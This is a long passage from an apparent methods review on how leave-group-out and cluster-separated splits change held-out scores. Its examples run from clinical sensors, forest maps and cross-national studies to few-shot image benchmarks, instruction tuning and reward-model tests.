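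The second obstacle is that researchers need to know how strongly the target population is correlated with the training categories. They can estimate correlations among the users they have sampled, but for other users they must collect some data or make an assumption. Rabinowicz and Rosset also assume that outcomes have the same overall distribution in the data and in future use. This assumption would fail in a new country where people like longer answers, and Rabinowicz and Rosset leave such cases to further research.

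### How many independent test categories there are

Correlation among the test categories also makes a held-out score less certain, even when the score is unbiased. Suppose researchers hold out J categories and report their average score. If each score has variance s² and every pair of scores has correlation r, the variance of the average is

s²(1 + (J − 1)r)/J

An average of K independent scores would have variance s²/K. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent test categories:

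K = J/(1 + (J − 1)r)

For four categories with r = 0.8, K is about 1.2, so testing on all four is only slightly more informative than testing on one. If scores typically vary by 5 percentage points between categories, the correct standard error is 4.6 points, but treating the four as independent gives 2.5 points.

Survey statisticians call the denominator, 1 + (J − 1)r, the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language-model tests in which several texts come from the same person. Even weak correlation matters when groups are large. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), test prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, and the design effect is 3.4, the same as for the four categories above. If the scores in a cluster are perfectly correlated,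 the cluster counts as a single observation (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024).

The r in this formula is the correlation between scores, which can differ from ρ, the correlation between effects. If the method guesses 0 for every category in a new cluster, its squared errors have correlation ρ². With ρ = 0.8 this is 0.64, and four categories then count as about 1.4 independent ones. Context examples lower r further because their noise is independent across categories. Researchers should therefore estimate r from the scores themselves, which is difficult with few clusters.

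Adding categories from the same cluster soon stops helping, because K cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 when r is 0.8. At that correlation, eight test categories from one cluster count as about 1.2 independent categories, and four from each of two unrelated clusters count as about 2.4.

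## What leave-group-out validation fixes and what it leaves

*Leave-group-out validation* removes all of one group's data from training, tests the model on that group, and repeats this for other groups. If each group is a person, the model can't score well just because it trained on that person's data. But training on data from the person's sister, neighbour or political allies can still raise its score, unless the researchers leave them out too.

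The usual test of an adaptive method already leaves out all of each test user's data except their context examples. Researchers in medicine, ecology and anthropology have longer experience with this safeguard, and with going further by leaving out whole blocks of related groups.

| Left out together | What can still connect training and test data | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | Other records from the same person | Accuracy on new records from known people |
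| All records from a person | Relatives, neighbours and people with similar views | Accuracy on new people from the same pool |
| A block of related people | Ties between blocks, including ones nobody measured | Accuracy on people about as unfamiliar as the block |

### Leaving out people instead of records

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, compared the splits in the first two rows of the table. They used smartphone data from 30 people doing activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs, cut into 10,299 records of about two and a half seconds each. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognize the activity. With a *subject-wise* split, which keeps each person's records together, the error was 27% for two people and fell to between 7% and 9% for 30. With a *record-wise*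 split, which ignores who produced each record, the error was 2% even with data from only two people, which hid the fact that two people were too few to learn from.

The problem is worse in diagnosis, where all of a person's records have the same label. Saeb and colleagues imagine two healthy people, who always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease, who always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that has seen other records from these four people can learn which speed belongs to whom and diagnose all their new records correctly. On people it hasn't seen, it would be right about half the time.

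They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, 28 of which used record-wise splits. Among the papers that reported an accuracy, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13% with subject-wise ones. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference, but record-wise splits also gave lower error in the experiment.

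Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, isolates the cause with a simulation of models that identify drones from their radio signals. Researchers usually cut a few long recordings into many short segments and split the segments at random between training and test sets. In the simulation, Shulman gave each recording a random signature unrelated to the type of drone, and set the signal so that the best possible accuracy on a new recording was about 65%. Without signatures, accuracy was 62% or 63% whether the test set held random segments or whole recordings left out of training. With signatures twice as large as the noise, accuracy rose to 99.5% on random segments but fell to 51.5% on left-out recordings, which means the model was nearly useless on new recordings.

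The simulation had only 16 recordings and 19 signature features. With so few recordings, some linear rule will always match every signature to the right label, even though the signatures mean nothing. Adding recordings didn't solve this, because random forests aren't limited to linear rules. With 64 recordings, the random split still gave 97%, compared with 54% for the split by recording.

When Shulman left out whole recordings of real signals from two drone models, the F1 score fell from 0.74 to 0.46. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and guessing scores about 0.5 here. In a second analysis in the same paper, the score for the same grouping was 0.52, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Two receivers had captured each flight at once, in separate files, and in the second analysis Shulman also left out both files together. The score was almost the same as when leaving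 out one, but this is weak evidence that related files are harmless, since the score was already near chance and had little room to fall.

### What subject-wise splits leave in place

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) is a three-part discussion published alongside the clinical paper, in which two of the paper's reviewers comment and its authors reply. Max Little, one of the reviewers, warns that a subject-wise split leaves many misleading patterns intact. Suppose all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the sick ones. A model could then appear to diagnose the disease by detecting signs of age, and it would succeed on every held-out person because they fit the same pattern. Readers might trust this result because the researchers had used the recommended split.

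Little also argues that record-wise splits are sometimes correct. In his model, each person's records cluster around that person's typical values but are otherwise independent. A random split then gives training and test sets with the same distribution, whereas a subject-wise split trains on some people's distributions and tests on others'. In a set of clinical recordings he examined, successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated, which fits this model.

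Little's argument holds if future records will come from the same people as the training data. But a clinic that diagnoses new patients will face the same change in distribution that he counts as a defect of the subject-wise test. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, says researchers should hold out whole patients if the model will diagnose new ones, and later measurements if it will track patients already in its training data.

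In their reply, the authors say that the subject-wise score they recommend is right "provided that subjects are recruited randomly from the target population". Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) similarly say in *Model validation in machine learning* that group-based splits in general estimate accuracy on new groups from a similar population. A claim about new hospitals requires leaving out whole hospitals, as Varoquaux and his co-workers did with scanning sites in a study of autism. Leaving out patients one by one would have kept other patients from the same scanner in the training set.

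### Relatives and neighbours

The effect of the second step varies greatly. Rosenblatt and colleagues measured both steps on the same brain scans. In one dataset, duplicating 20% of the participants, so that the same person could be in both the training and test sets, raised the correlation between predicted and true reasoning scores by 0.14. Splitting families between the training and test sets in that dataset didn't change the correlation.

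One reason is that 471 of the 605 participants had no relatives in the data. In simulations, splitting families had a larger effect when a larger share of participants had a relative. The effect remained small even among twins, and it did not depend much on how similar the twins were in the trait being predicted.

Across the datasets, duplicated participants raised the correlation by up to 0.45 with support vector regression, a common method, but by no more than 0.17 with a simpler method designed for brain networks. Even when the average effect is small, the error in a single study can be large. Splitting families changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.12 and +0.13 in samples of 400 people, and by between −0.34 and +0.25 in samples of 100.

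Forest maps give the opposite result. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to predict the weight of trees per hectare in central Africa from satellite images, climate, terrain and soil. Their data covered 28,225 one-kilometre squares, each with a value averaged over at least three forest plots. Splitting the squares at random therefore kept each square's plots together, and in this sense already left out whole groups. With this split, the model appeared to explain 53% of the variation (R² = 0.53).

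They then divided the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and left out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, only slightly below the 82 they got by predicting the average everywhere.

In another test they removed all training squares within a chosen distance of the test square. R² was 0.50 with no minimum distance, about 0.15 at 50 km, and close to zero beyond 100 km. They discarded test squares whose climate or other conditions fell outside the range left in training, so the drop wasn't simply due to unfamiliar conditions. The curve also suggests that some accuracy remained when they held out whole clusters because squares near the edge of one cluster still had close neighbours in the next.

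The model had mostly learned to recognize each square's location. A model given only the coordinates did about as well, and Ploton and colleagues could use a square's climate and satellite data to predict its location to within about 25 km. An adaptive method could similarly use a few context examples to infer which training users someone resembles, then answer as those users would.

Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the contrast. Most people in the brain-scan study had no relatives in the data, while most forest squares had many close neighbours. The forest study also used a method that adapts easily to local patterns, and the problem was less obvious with linear models on the same data.

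Ecologists call the practice of leaving out whole regions *block cross-validation*. Roberts and colleagues argued for it in 2017 for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical or phylogenetic structure, so a block can be a period of time, a region, a site or a branch of an evolutionary tree. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) describes the usual rule for choosing block size, which counts a test point as independent only if it is farther from the training data than the distance at which the data stop being correlated.

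### Galton's problem

Anthropologists face the same difficulty when they compare societies. They call it *Galton's problem*, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s in response to a comparative study of marriage customs. If 20 societies share a custom because they inherited it from a common ancestor or copied it from one another, they provide far fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence about what causes the custom.

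Nations have the same kinds of ties. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which are more than 1,500 km apart but share customs and have related languages that go back to a common Polynesian population. They estimated how much of the variation between nations in eight measures of economic development and cultural values could be explained by geographic distance and by shared ancestry, measured through the family tree of languages. One or both often explained more than half of the variation in a measure.

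Ties of ancestry and geography don't always coincide. Claessens and colleagues found strong evidence that ancestry affected cultural "tightness", meaning how strictly a society enforces its norms, and that geography did not. Leaving out geographic blocks could therefore miss resemblance due to shared ancestry entirely. For instance, a test that left out all of South America would still have Spain and Portugal in the training data.

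Ignoring such ties can produce false findings. Claessens and colleagues simulated pairs of causally unrelated variables for 236 nations. When both variables followed a strong geographic pattern, ordinary regression produced false positives in as many as 77% of the datasets, instead of the expected 5%. When both followed a strong pattern of ancestry, the figure was 36%. Controlling for latitude or for each nation's main language family still left the rate above 50% in the geographic case. They also reanalysed 12 published cross-national correlations, and half became compatible with no association once they controlled for both kinds of tie.

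These are false findings about relationships between variables, not inflated scores on held-out nations, so the percentages don't carry over to tests of adaptive methods. But both problems come from treating related nations as independent. A test that leaves out one country removes all of that country's respondents but keeps the countries culturally related to it.

Anthropologists have tried to avoid the problem by choosing societies that are not closely related. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 cultures, was designed for this purpose, but Claessens and colleagues note that it is hard to remove every tie and that a smaller sample makes real effects harder to detect. *Parasites and politics* raises another problem, that the variables themselves tend to vary together. Two countries with no common history may give similar survey answers because both are rich and have ageing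 populations, and grouping countries by geography or language would not put them in the same block.

### Building the left-out group from a model's correlations

When categories are related in several ways at once, it is hard to choose blocks by hand. Liu and Rue propose a method that builds a separate left-out group for each test point, using the correlations in a fitted statistical model:

1. Fit the model to all the data. It gives every data point an underlying value, called a linear predictor, which adds up the effects of things like region, season and measured characteristics.
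2. Calculate the correlation between the test point's linear predictor and everyone else's.
3. Rank the other points by the size of this correlation, ignoring its sign, because a strong negative correlation is just as informative as a positive one. Points with equal correlations form a "level set".
4. Leave out the top m level sets, which include the test point itself, and predict the test point from the remaining data.

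Adin and colleagues give a small example with ten data points in five pairs. The correlation with the test point is 1 for the first pair, 0.9 for the second, 0.8 for the third, −0.1 for the fourth and 0 for the fifth. With m = 3, the value that Liu and Rue suggest, the method leaves out the first three pairs. The other four points provide very little information about the test point.

The correlations can come from the model's structure alone or from the model after it has been fitted to the data. Liu and Rue compare the two on a map of oral cancer in Germany. Groups based on structure alone contained only neighbouring districts, while some groups based on the fitted model, whose data included tobacco consumption, also contained districts that were far apart. Liu and Rue recommend using the fitted model when researchers don't know in advance which relationships matter. This version is also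 more relevant to preferences, where the important ties may not follow any obvious label.

Leave-group-out validation can correct a wrong choice of model. In the temperature simulation described earlier, leave-one-out testing slightly favoured a model that copied neighbouring readings, but that model then forecast badly. With automatic groups, Adin and colleagues got a root mean squared error of 0.55 for the neighbour model and 0.35 for the model based on solar radiation, which did forecast better. But the neighbour model's error in the actual forecasts was 0.80, so leave-group-out validation still underestimated it. Each left-out group covered only a few consecutive readings, while the forecasts reached up to 100 steps ahead.

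The choice of m sets how hard the test is, but it doesn't match the test to a target population. Liu and Rue offer the method mainly for cases where researchers have no clearly defined prediction task. In one simulated time series, they found that leaving out a single point was about as hard as forecasting 0.4 steps ahead, and that m = 2 was about as hard as forecasting one step ahead. They caution that this conversion holds only for that model. The groups also depend on the fitted model, so a relationship missing from the model could also be missing from the groups.

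Their software avoids refitting the model for every group, which let them apply it to 127,224 observations of dengue fever in Brazil. This shortcut works for a class of statistical models that doesn't include neural networks. A researcher could still use a model from this class to choose the groups for an adaptive method, but would have to retrain the method for each group or combine groups into larger blocks.

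### When blocked validation is too pessimistic

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject the forest study's approach. They argue that a map's accuracy is its average accuracy over every place on it, including places close to the training data. Blocked validation tests the map only at places far from the training data, so it underestimates the map's accuracy.

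Their preferred solution is to collect new test data by *probability sampling*, which *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) defines as sampling in which every place in the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The estimate is then unbiased however strongly neighbouring places are correlated, because places near to and far from the training data enter the test in the right proportions. For an adaptive method, the equivalent would be to recruit a random sample of the target users and test on them.

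Without such a sample, researchers have to split the data they have. Wadoux and colleagues tested the options by treating an existing map of forest in the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 squares, trained a random forest on them, and compared each method's estimated error with the true error over the whole area, repeating this 500 times for each way of drawing the squares. Random cross-validation was almost unbiased when the squares were spread evenly or randomly, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both blocked methods overestimated the error in every case, and by more than random cross-validation underestimated it when the squares were clustered.

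The blocked tests were severe partly because of their settings. One of them removed all training data within 350 km of the test square, in an area of 928 by 1,642 km. For a square near the middle, this excludes about a quarter of the area. The tested model then lacks information that the final model, trained on all the data, will have. Little makes a similar objection to leaving out people, since removing a person may also remove a pattern that nobody else in the data shows.

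Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the simulation and added two cases, one in which part of the area had no training data and one in which the model had to predict for a new region. They compared test points with places on the map by their distance to the nearest training point. Random splits matched the map's distances only when the training data were randomly spread. Block splits made the test distances much too long in every case except the new region.

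Even there, blocked validation was too optimistic, because the new region had conditions that appeared nowhere in the training data. A blocked score is therefore not a worst-case estimate. A method that scores 58% on a held-out cluster of users could do worse on users who differ from everyone in the dataset.

Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing a split whose distances match those in actual use. This method gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region. It requires knowing where predictions will be needed, which is easy for a map but much harder for a chatbot's future users.

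The dispute is partly about what the test is for. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), a study of how to evaluate predictive models, warns that its results may not apply to the accuracy of maps. Wadoux and colleagues find this distinction between models and maps unclear, and say that the forest study assessed a map. They are right that the forest study's blocked score isn't the map's average accuracy. But the study also found that coordinates alone predict about as well as satellite and climate data. That finding is evidence about what the model had learned, and a test of average accuracy would have missed it.

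Both sides are right, but for different target populations. A split gives a good estimate when its test set is as close to the training data as the target population is. Most uses fall somewhere between the random split and the blocked split. In the earlier Gaussian example with 15 context examples, the random split gave an error of 0.161, and a split that removes every relative would give 0.211. If 80% of the target population have a relative in training, the true error is 0.165 and the random split is nearly right. If only 20% do, the true error is 0.199 and the blocked split is closer. The two splits are equally far off at 43%.

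## Held-out tasks in meta-learning and language-model benchmarks

miniImageNet, for years the standard image benchmark for meta-learning, has "pipe organ" as a training class and "electric guitar" as a test class. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* that both are musical instruments, and that new classes won't always have such close relatives in training. They built another benchmark, tieredImageNet, which keeps each family of related classes on one side of the split.

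Both benchmarks test *few-shot classification*. In a typical test task, a method receives one or five labelled images from each of five classes that were absent from its training, then sorts new images into those classes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The labelled images are the context examples, and the task is the category that the method adapts to. Researchers draw many tasks at random from the test classes and report the average accuracy.

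miniImageNet has 100 classes with 600 images each. A random 64 of them are for training, 16 for validation (choosing a method's settings) and 20 for testing. tieredImageNet has 608 classes in 34 families, such as "musical instrument" and "insect", which come from ImageNet's own hierarchy. Ren and colleagues put 20 families in training, 6 in validation and 8 in the test. This is a *cluster-separated split*, meaning one that holds out whole clusters of similar categories together.

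Splitting by family separates training classes from test classes only to the extent that the families differ. For example, "working dog" is a test family, while "hound" and "terrier" are training families. Ren and colleagues deliberately chose test families at various distances from the training families, and some, such as "geological formation", are quite unlike anything in training. The average score combines results from the similar and dissimilar test families.

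Scores are higher on tieredImageNet than on miniImageNet, though they should be lower if training classes related to the test classes were the main reason for high miniImageNet scores. The table gives results for two methods. A prototypical network, which Ren and colleagues tested, averages the labelled images of each class in a learned feature space and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple baseline that fine-tunes the whole network on each new task, using both the labelled images and the unlabelled test images.

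| Method | Labelled images per class | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 1 | 43.6% | 46.5% |
| Prototypical network | 5 | 59.1% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning baseline | 1 | 65.7% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning baseline | 5 | 78.4% | 85.5% |

But tieredImageNet also has more training data than miniImageNet, with 351 training classes instead of 64 and about 12 times as many training images. Dhillon and colleagues found that adding miniImageNet's 16 validation classes to the training set raised their one-image score from 65.7% to 68.1%. The extra training data in tieredImageNet could easily have hidden the effect of removing related classes, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much overlap inflated the older scores.

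### Changing the split and keeping the images

Arnold and Sha (2021) made a better comparison in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning* by using the same images and changing only the split. They replaced tieredImageNet's split by family with a random split of the same classes. A prototypical network's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.5% with five labelled images per class. Scores were 4 to 8 points higher on the random split across three methods, with one or five labelled images per class.

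The gap was much larger on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 classes in 20 families of five. With five labelled images per class, methods scored 18 to 22 points higher on a random split than on FC100, a standard split by family. Not all of this gap comes from training on classes related to the test classes, because FC100's test tasks are also harder in themselves. FC100 has only four test families, so every task with five classes includes at least two from the same family, and these are harder to tell apart.

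Arnold and Sha also developed a way to set the distance between training and test classes without a hierarchy:

1. Train a network on all the classes, and represent each class by the average of its images' feature vectors.
2. Place a training centre and a test centre among these averages. Each centre defines a probability distribution over the classes, based on their distances from it.
3. Move the centres to minimize J = −Σ log ½(p_train(y) + p_test(y)) + λ(D − R)², where the sum is over classes y. The first term rewards centres that fit the classes well. D is the divergence between the two distributions, R is the divergence the researcher wants, and λ sets how strictly to enforce it.
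4. Assign the 60% of classes most typical of the training distribution to training, and divide the rest between validation and test.

On all five datasets they tried, accuracy fell as the divergence rose. A prototypical network given five labelled images of each miniImageNet class scored 69.7% on a random split, 66.6% at a divergence of 0.04 and 60.4% at 0.96. This supports the premise that scores rise with closeness, but it has the same complication as FC100. Arnold and Sha say that a test set is hardest when it is both far from the training classes and tightly clustered, and their method tends to produce both. The divergence also predicted the difficulty of single tasks only moderately well, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.73 on four other datasets.

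The distances between feature vectors often did not match how similar the classes were in meaning. "Traffic light" and "theatre" were close together, apparently because both contain a lot of red, while orangutans and macaques were far apart. Splitting classes by meaning can therefore leave test classes that look very similar to training classes.

Sbai, Couprie and Aubry (2020), in *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification*, kept the test classes fixed and changed the training classes. A simple classifier got 79.0% on miniImageNet's test classes after training on the benchmark's own 64 training classes, and 75.5% after training on the same number of images from 64 random classes in a pool of 6,000 others. The gap was also between 3 and 4 points for two other methods. Sbai and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's training classes are correlated with its test classes.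 To check this, they chose training classes by their similarity to the test classes. The closest classes gave the best results, and the farthest gave the worst.

These 3 or 4 points are probably the closest thing to a direct estimate of category leakage in miniImageNet, if the target population is classes no more closely related to the training set than random classes would be. The estimate is rough because it rests on three runs and the two pools may differ in other ways, such as image quality. The difference was far greater for a narrower subject. On a test of bird species, training on 100 other bird species gave 90.3%, while training on 64 random classes gave 58.0%, even though the random classes supplied more than six times as many images.

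### Familiar parts in new combinations

Arnold and Sha say that a random split of classes treats training and test tasks as coming from the same distribution, which makes the scores too optimistic. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) argues that even a random split produces two different distributions. A task here consists of five classes. miniImageNet's 64 training classes can form about 900 million ordered tasks, but none of them contains a test class. If training and test tasks came from one distribution, the same classes would regularly appear in both.

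Setlur and colleagues note that when the test classes are a random sample from a larger set, the expected score equals the score on the larger set. A random split of classes, like a random split of users, is therefore a fair test of performance on new ones from the same pool, even though Setlur and colleagues call the tasks "out-of-distribution." Arnold and Sha's objection applies to classes from outside that pool.

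One of their experiments closely resembles a test of personalization. Each simulated shopper likes shoes that have two particular attributes. The method sees a few shoes that the shopper likes and a few that the shopper doesn't, and then has to classify others. In one version, training and test shoppers both have random pairs of attributes from the same list of 36. In the other, the test shoppers' attributes come from a separate list that the method never trained on. With five examples of each kind, the scores were:

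| Method | Attributes from the training list | New attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 86.6% | 74.7% |
| Ridge regression on learned features | 85.6% | 73.5% |
| Support vector machine on learned features | 85.1% | 72.8% |
| First-order MAML | 80.1% | 68.1% |

MAML, like the method of Cai and colleagues, learns starting weights that can be fitted quickly. Every method scored about 12 points lower on the new attributes, perhaps partly because they are harder to see in a photograph. Even so, a company that reported only the first column would greatly overestimate how well its method works for shoppers with new tastes. The first column measures much the same ability as the test by Shenfeld and colleagues on 84 simulated users, where every user combined traits from one short list. The first column's test is easier, though, because all but 16 of its attribute pairs had also occurred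 in training.

Setlur and colleagues also found that the best method depended on the test. Prototypical networks beat support vector machines on the shoppers and on a handwriting dataset where each writer is a task, but lost to them on miniImageNet. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. That can't be the whole explanation, since the methods kept the same order on shoppers with new attributes. Their better evidence comes from testing the same trained models on new images of the training classes and on new classes. The order of the methods also changed between these two tests, even though the images came from the same source.

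With few test classes, the ranking of models can also change by chance. Setlur and colleagues took two trained models whose accuracy differed by 0.5 points over 120 classes and compared them on random sets of 20, the number in miniImageNet's test set. The worse model scored higher 15% of the time. In a similar comparison over 552 classes, the worse model scored higher in 20% of the sets of 20 classes and in none of the sets of 160. Many published improvements were about this size, so some of them may have depended on which 20 classes were in the test.

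### Holding out whole datasets

In *Meta-Dataset*, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) went further and held out entire datasets. They combined ten image collections, including ImageNet and collections of drawings, handwritten characters, aircraft and traffic signs. In one version, they trained only on ImageNet and tested on new classes from all ten. The table compares a prototypical network with a baseline that trains an ordinary classifier and then fine-tunes it on each new task.

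| Test images | Prototypical network | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new classes | 50.5% | 45.8% |
| Birds | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| MSCOCO (everyday objects) | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Aircraft | 53.1% | 68.7% |
| Traffic signs | 47.1% | 66.8% |

The prototypical network scored higher than the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet but almost 20 points lower on traffic signs, so a researcher who tested only on ImageNet would have chosen the wrong method for them. The prototypical network also scored higher on the new datasets of birds and everyday objects, but ImageNet's photographs include those too, so a dataset held out by name may still have familiar contents.

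Arnold and Sha found a similar pattern, in which methods that adjust the whole network lost less accuracy as distance grew. On their hardest CIFAR-100 split, full fine-tuning got 71.0%, while a prototypical network got 50.5%. On the hardest split of a dataset of faces, however, the prototypical network was ahead by 2 points. These image results suggest that adaptive alignment methods that change little for each new user may look best when users resemble the training population, and lose that advantage elsewhere. This would need to be tested on language models.

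In a second version, Triantafillou and colleagues trained on classes from eight of the ten datasets. This raised the prototypical network's accuracy by 16 to 20 points on handwritten characters, drawings and aircraft. It changed accuracy by less than 2 points on birds, textures, fungi and flowers, although the training set now included other classes from those datasets. Adding a close relative to the training set helped much more when ImageNet contained nothing similar. This fits the Gaussian model, where the first relative provides most of the benefit.

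Later papers on this benchmark often separate the two kinds of novelty. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021), for example, treats new classes from the eight training datasets as "seen domains" and five other datasets as "unseen domains". The "unseen" label still needs some care, because one of those five datasets is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the training data include Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters.

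### Test tasks that are too easy

tieredImageNet solved the problem of the organ and the guitar, but it has a different fault. Bennequin, Tami and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality*, looked at which classes appear together in its test tasks. A typical task was to distinguish a bathtub, a cabbage, a pizza, a cardoon and a schipperke (a breed of dog). In their own industrial work they had needed to distinguish similar things, such as one circuit board from another.

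They measured how dissimilar a task's classes are by the average squared distance between them in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Drawing test classes at random almost always produced tasks with very dissimilar classes. They then drew 5,000 new tasks from the same 160 test classes, favouring combinations of classes with related meanings while using every class about equally often.

Accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points for all six methods. A prototypical network with five labelled images per class dropped from 82.8% to 70.8%. With one image per class, it scored 62.9% on the quarter of the new tasks with the least similar classes and 42.0% on the quarter with the most similar classes. The ranking of the methods stayed roughly the same.

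The two tests differed in how hard it was to tell the classes in each task apart. This is not category leakage, because both tests used the same trained models and the same test classes, which were equally close to training in both. A cluster-separated split therefore doesn't make a score realistic if the test tasks are unlike those in real use. Preference tests can have the same fault. If one of two responses is plainly bad, a method can predict the user's choice without knowing anything about the user.

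### Task clusters in instruction tuning

Language-model researchers adopted cluster-separated splits to test whether models could follow instructions for new kinds of task. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on existing datasets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). To test the model on one cluster, they fine-tuned a separate copy on the other clusters.

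Some earlier studies counted a task as unseen if its own dataset was absent from training, so a model could be trained on one natural language inference dataset and tested on another. Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if training included no dataset from any task cluster it belonged to. Under this rule, their model, FLAN, outperformed the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt.

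The result depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries between task clusters. They judged paraphrase too close to inference, so they removed each from training when testing the other. They also removed a cluster that mixed reading comprehension with common sense when they tested either of those two categories. But they kept ordinary reading comprehension in training when they tested inference. That cluster includes BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and deciding whether a passage supports a "yes" is fairly similar to deciding whether a statement follows from it. Another researcher might reasonably have removed this cluster as well.

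One could test how much related training tasks matter by removing them one at a time and measuring the drop in performance. Wei and colleagues instead held out three clusters and added seven others to the training set in order of size. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis. The clusters were always added in the same order, so the experiment can't show which training cluster helped which test cluster, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

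Another of their experiments suggests that resemblance between tasks wasn't the whole explanation. When they fine-tuned the model on the same tasks without the instructions, it did substantially worse on held-out clusters. Removing the instructions should have mattered less if the model had gained only from training on related tasks. This model might have done worse because it first saw instructions in the test, but a version trained with dataset names in place of instructions also did worse, even when the test used names too. That comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because the name of an unfamiliar dataset reveals less about the task than an instruction does. Still, FLAN probably learned something general about following instructions.

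### Reward models and safety classifiers

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were asking similar questions about reward models. The closest equivalent to holding out a task cluster is a *leave-one-dataset-out test*, which is leave-group-out validation with each preference dataset as a group.

This kind of test is especially useful when a model can recognize where an example came from. Suppose a safety classifier learns to flag harmful requests from one dataset of only harmful requests and another of only harmless ones. It could tell them apart by writing style alone. This shortcut would raise its score on a random split of the requests, just as recognizing recordings raised the scores of Shulman's simulated drone detectors on random segments. The shortcut would probably fail on a dataset from a third source.

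The difficulty of a held-out test depends on what remains in training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models under changes in preferences, with strong models learning from weaker models' labels. Three of its datasets concern helpfulness: Anthropic Helpful, with 115,396 training pairs, UltraFeedback, with 53,748, and HelpSteer3, with 17,708. A fourth, Anthropic Harmless, has 42,254 pairs about harmlessness. Holding out HelpSteer3 would still leave about 169,000 pairs about helpfulness, while holding out Anthropic Harmless would remove every pair about harmlessness. An average over the four tests would combine three easier tests with one that is probably much harder.

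*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a way to measure closeness instead of judging it by name. It compares four reward models that were each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset and all tested on UltraFeedback, one of the four training sources. The models shared a frozen language model and differed only in a small final layer. Accuracy depended partly on "connectivity", which is roughly how well the training comparisons cover those in the test. Connectivity explained differences that the size of the reward gaps alone did not. Four training sets are too few to establish a general rule, and another reward model supplied the test labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model. Still, the result is consistent with closeness raising scores.

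Other recent benchmarks change the test material. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people, whereas most earlier reward-model benchmarks reused prompts from well-known evaluations. A reward model is therefore less likely to have been trained on the test prompts, but new prompts don't guarantee new preferences, because they can still call for a familiar kind of answer.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well reward models handle varied preferences. Each prompt describes a situation in which only one of several candidate responses is appropriate, and each has two paraphrases. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly 49.27% of the time, which is good evidence that current reward models handle varied preferences poorly. The result doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the preferences' distance from the training data, because the 24 models were trained on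 different data and the benchmark doesn't separate familiar preferences from unfamiliar ones.

### Exposure through pretraining

A model may have been exposed to a task in pretraining even if the task is absent from fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues removed all translation datasets from fine-tuning before testing FLAN on translation, but about 10% of the base model's pretraining text was in languages other than English. FLAN translated well into English but less well from English, which they say one might expect from a model pretrained mostly on English.

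A demographic group can likewise be missing from an adaptive method's training data even though the base model was trained on millions of pages by and about its members. The method's score on that group is then weak evidence of how well it would work for groups that rarely appear online. Researchers can't easily remove this kind of exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues could search for reworded test questions, but when a model has general knowledge of a group, there may be no copied text to find.

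Image experiments show the effect on a smaller scale, with pretraining making some "new" datasets easier than others. Triantafillou and colleagues started some of their methods from a network already trained on ImageNet. This often helped on natural photographs, including two datasets of plants and fungi, but lowered accuracy on handwritten characters and drawings.

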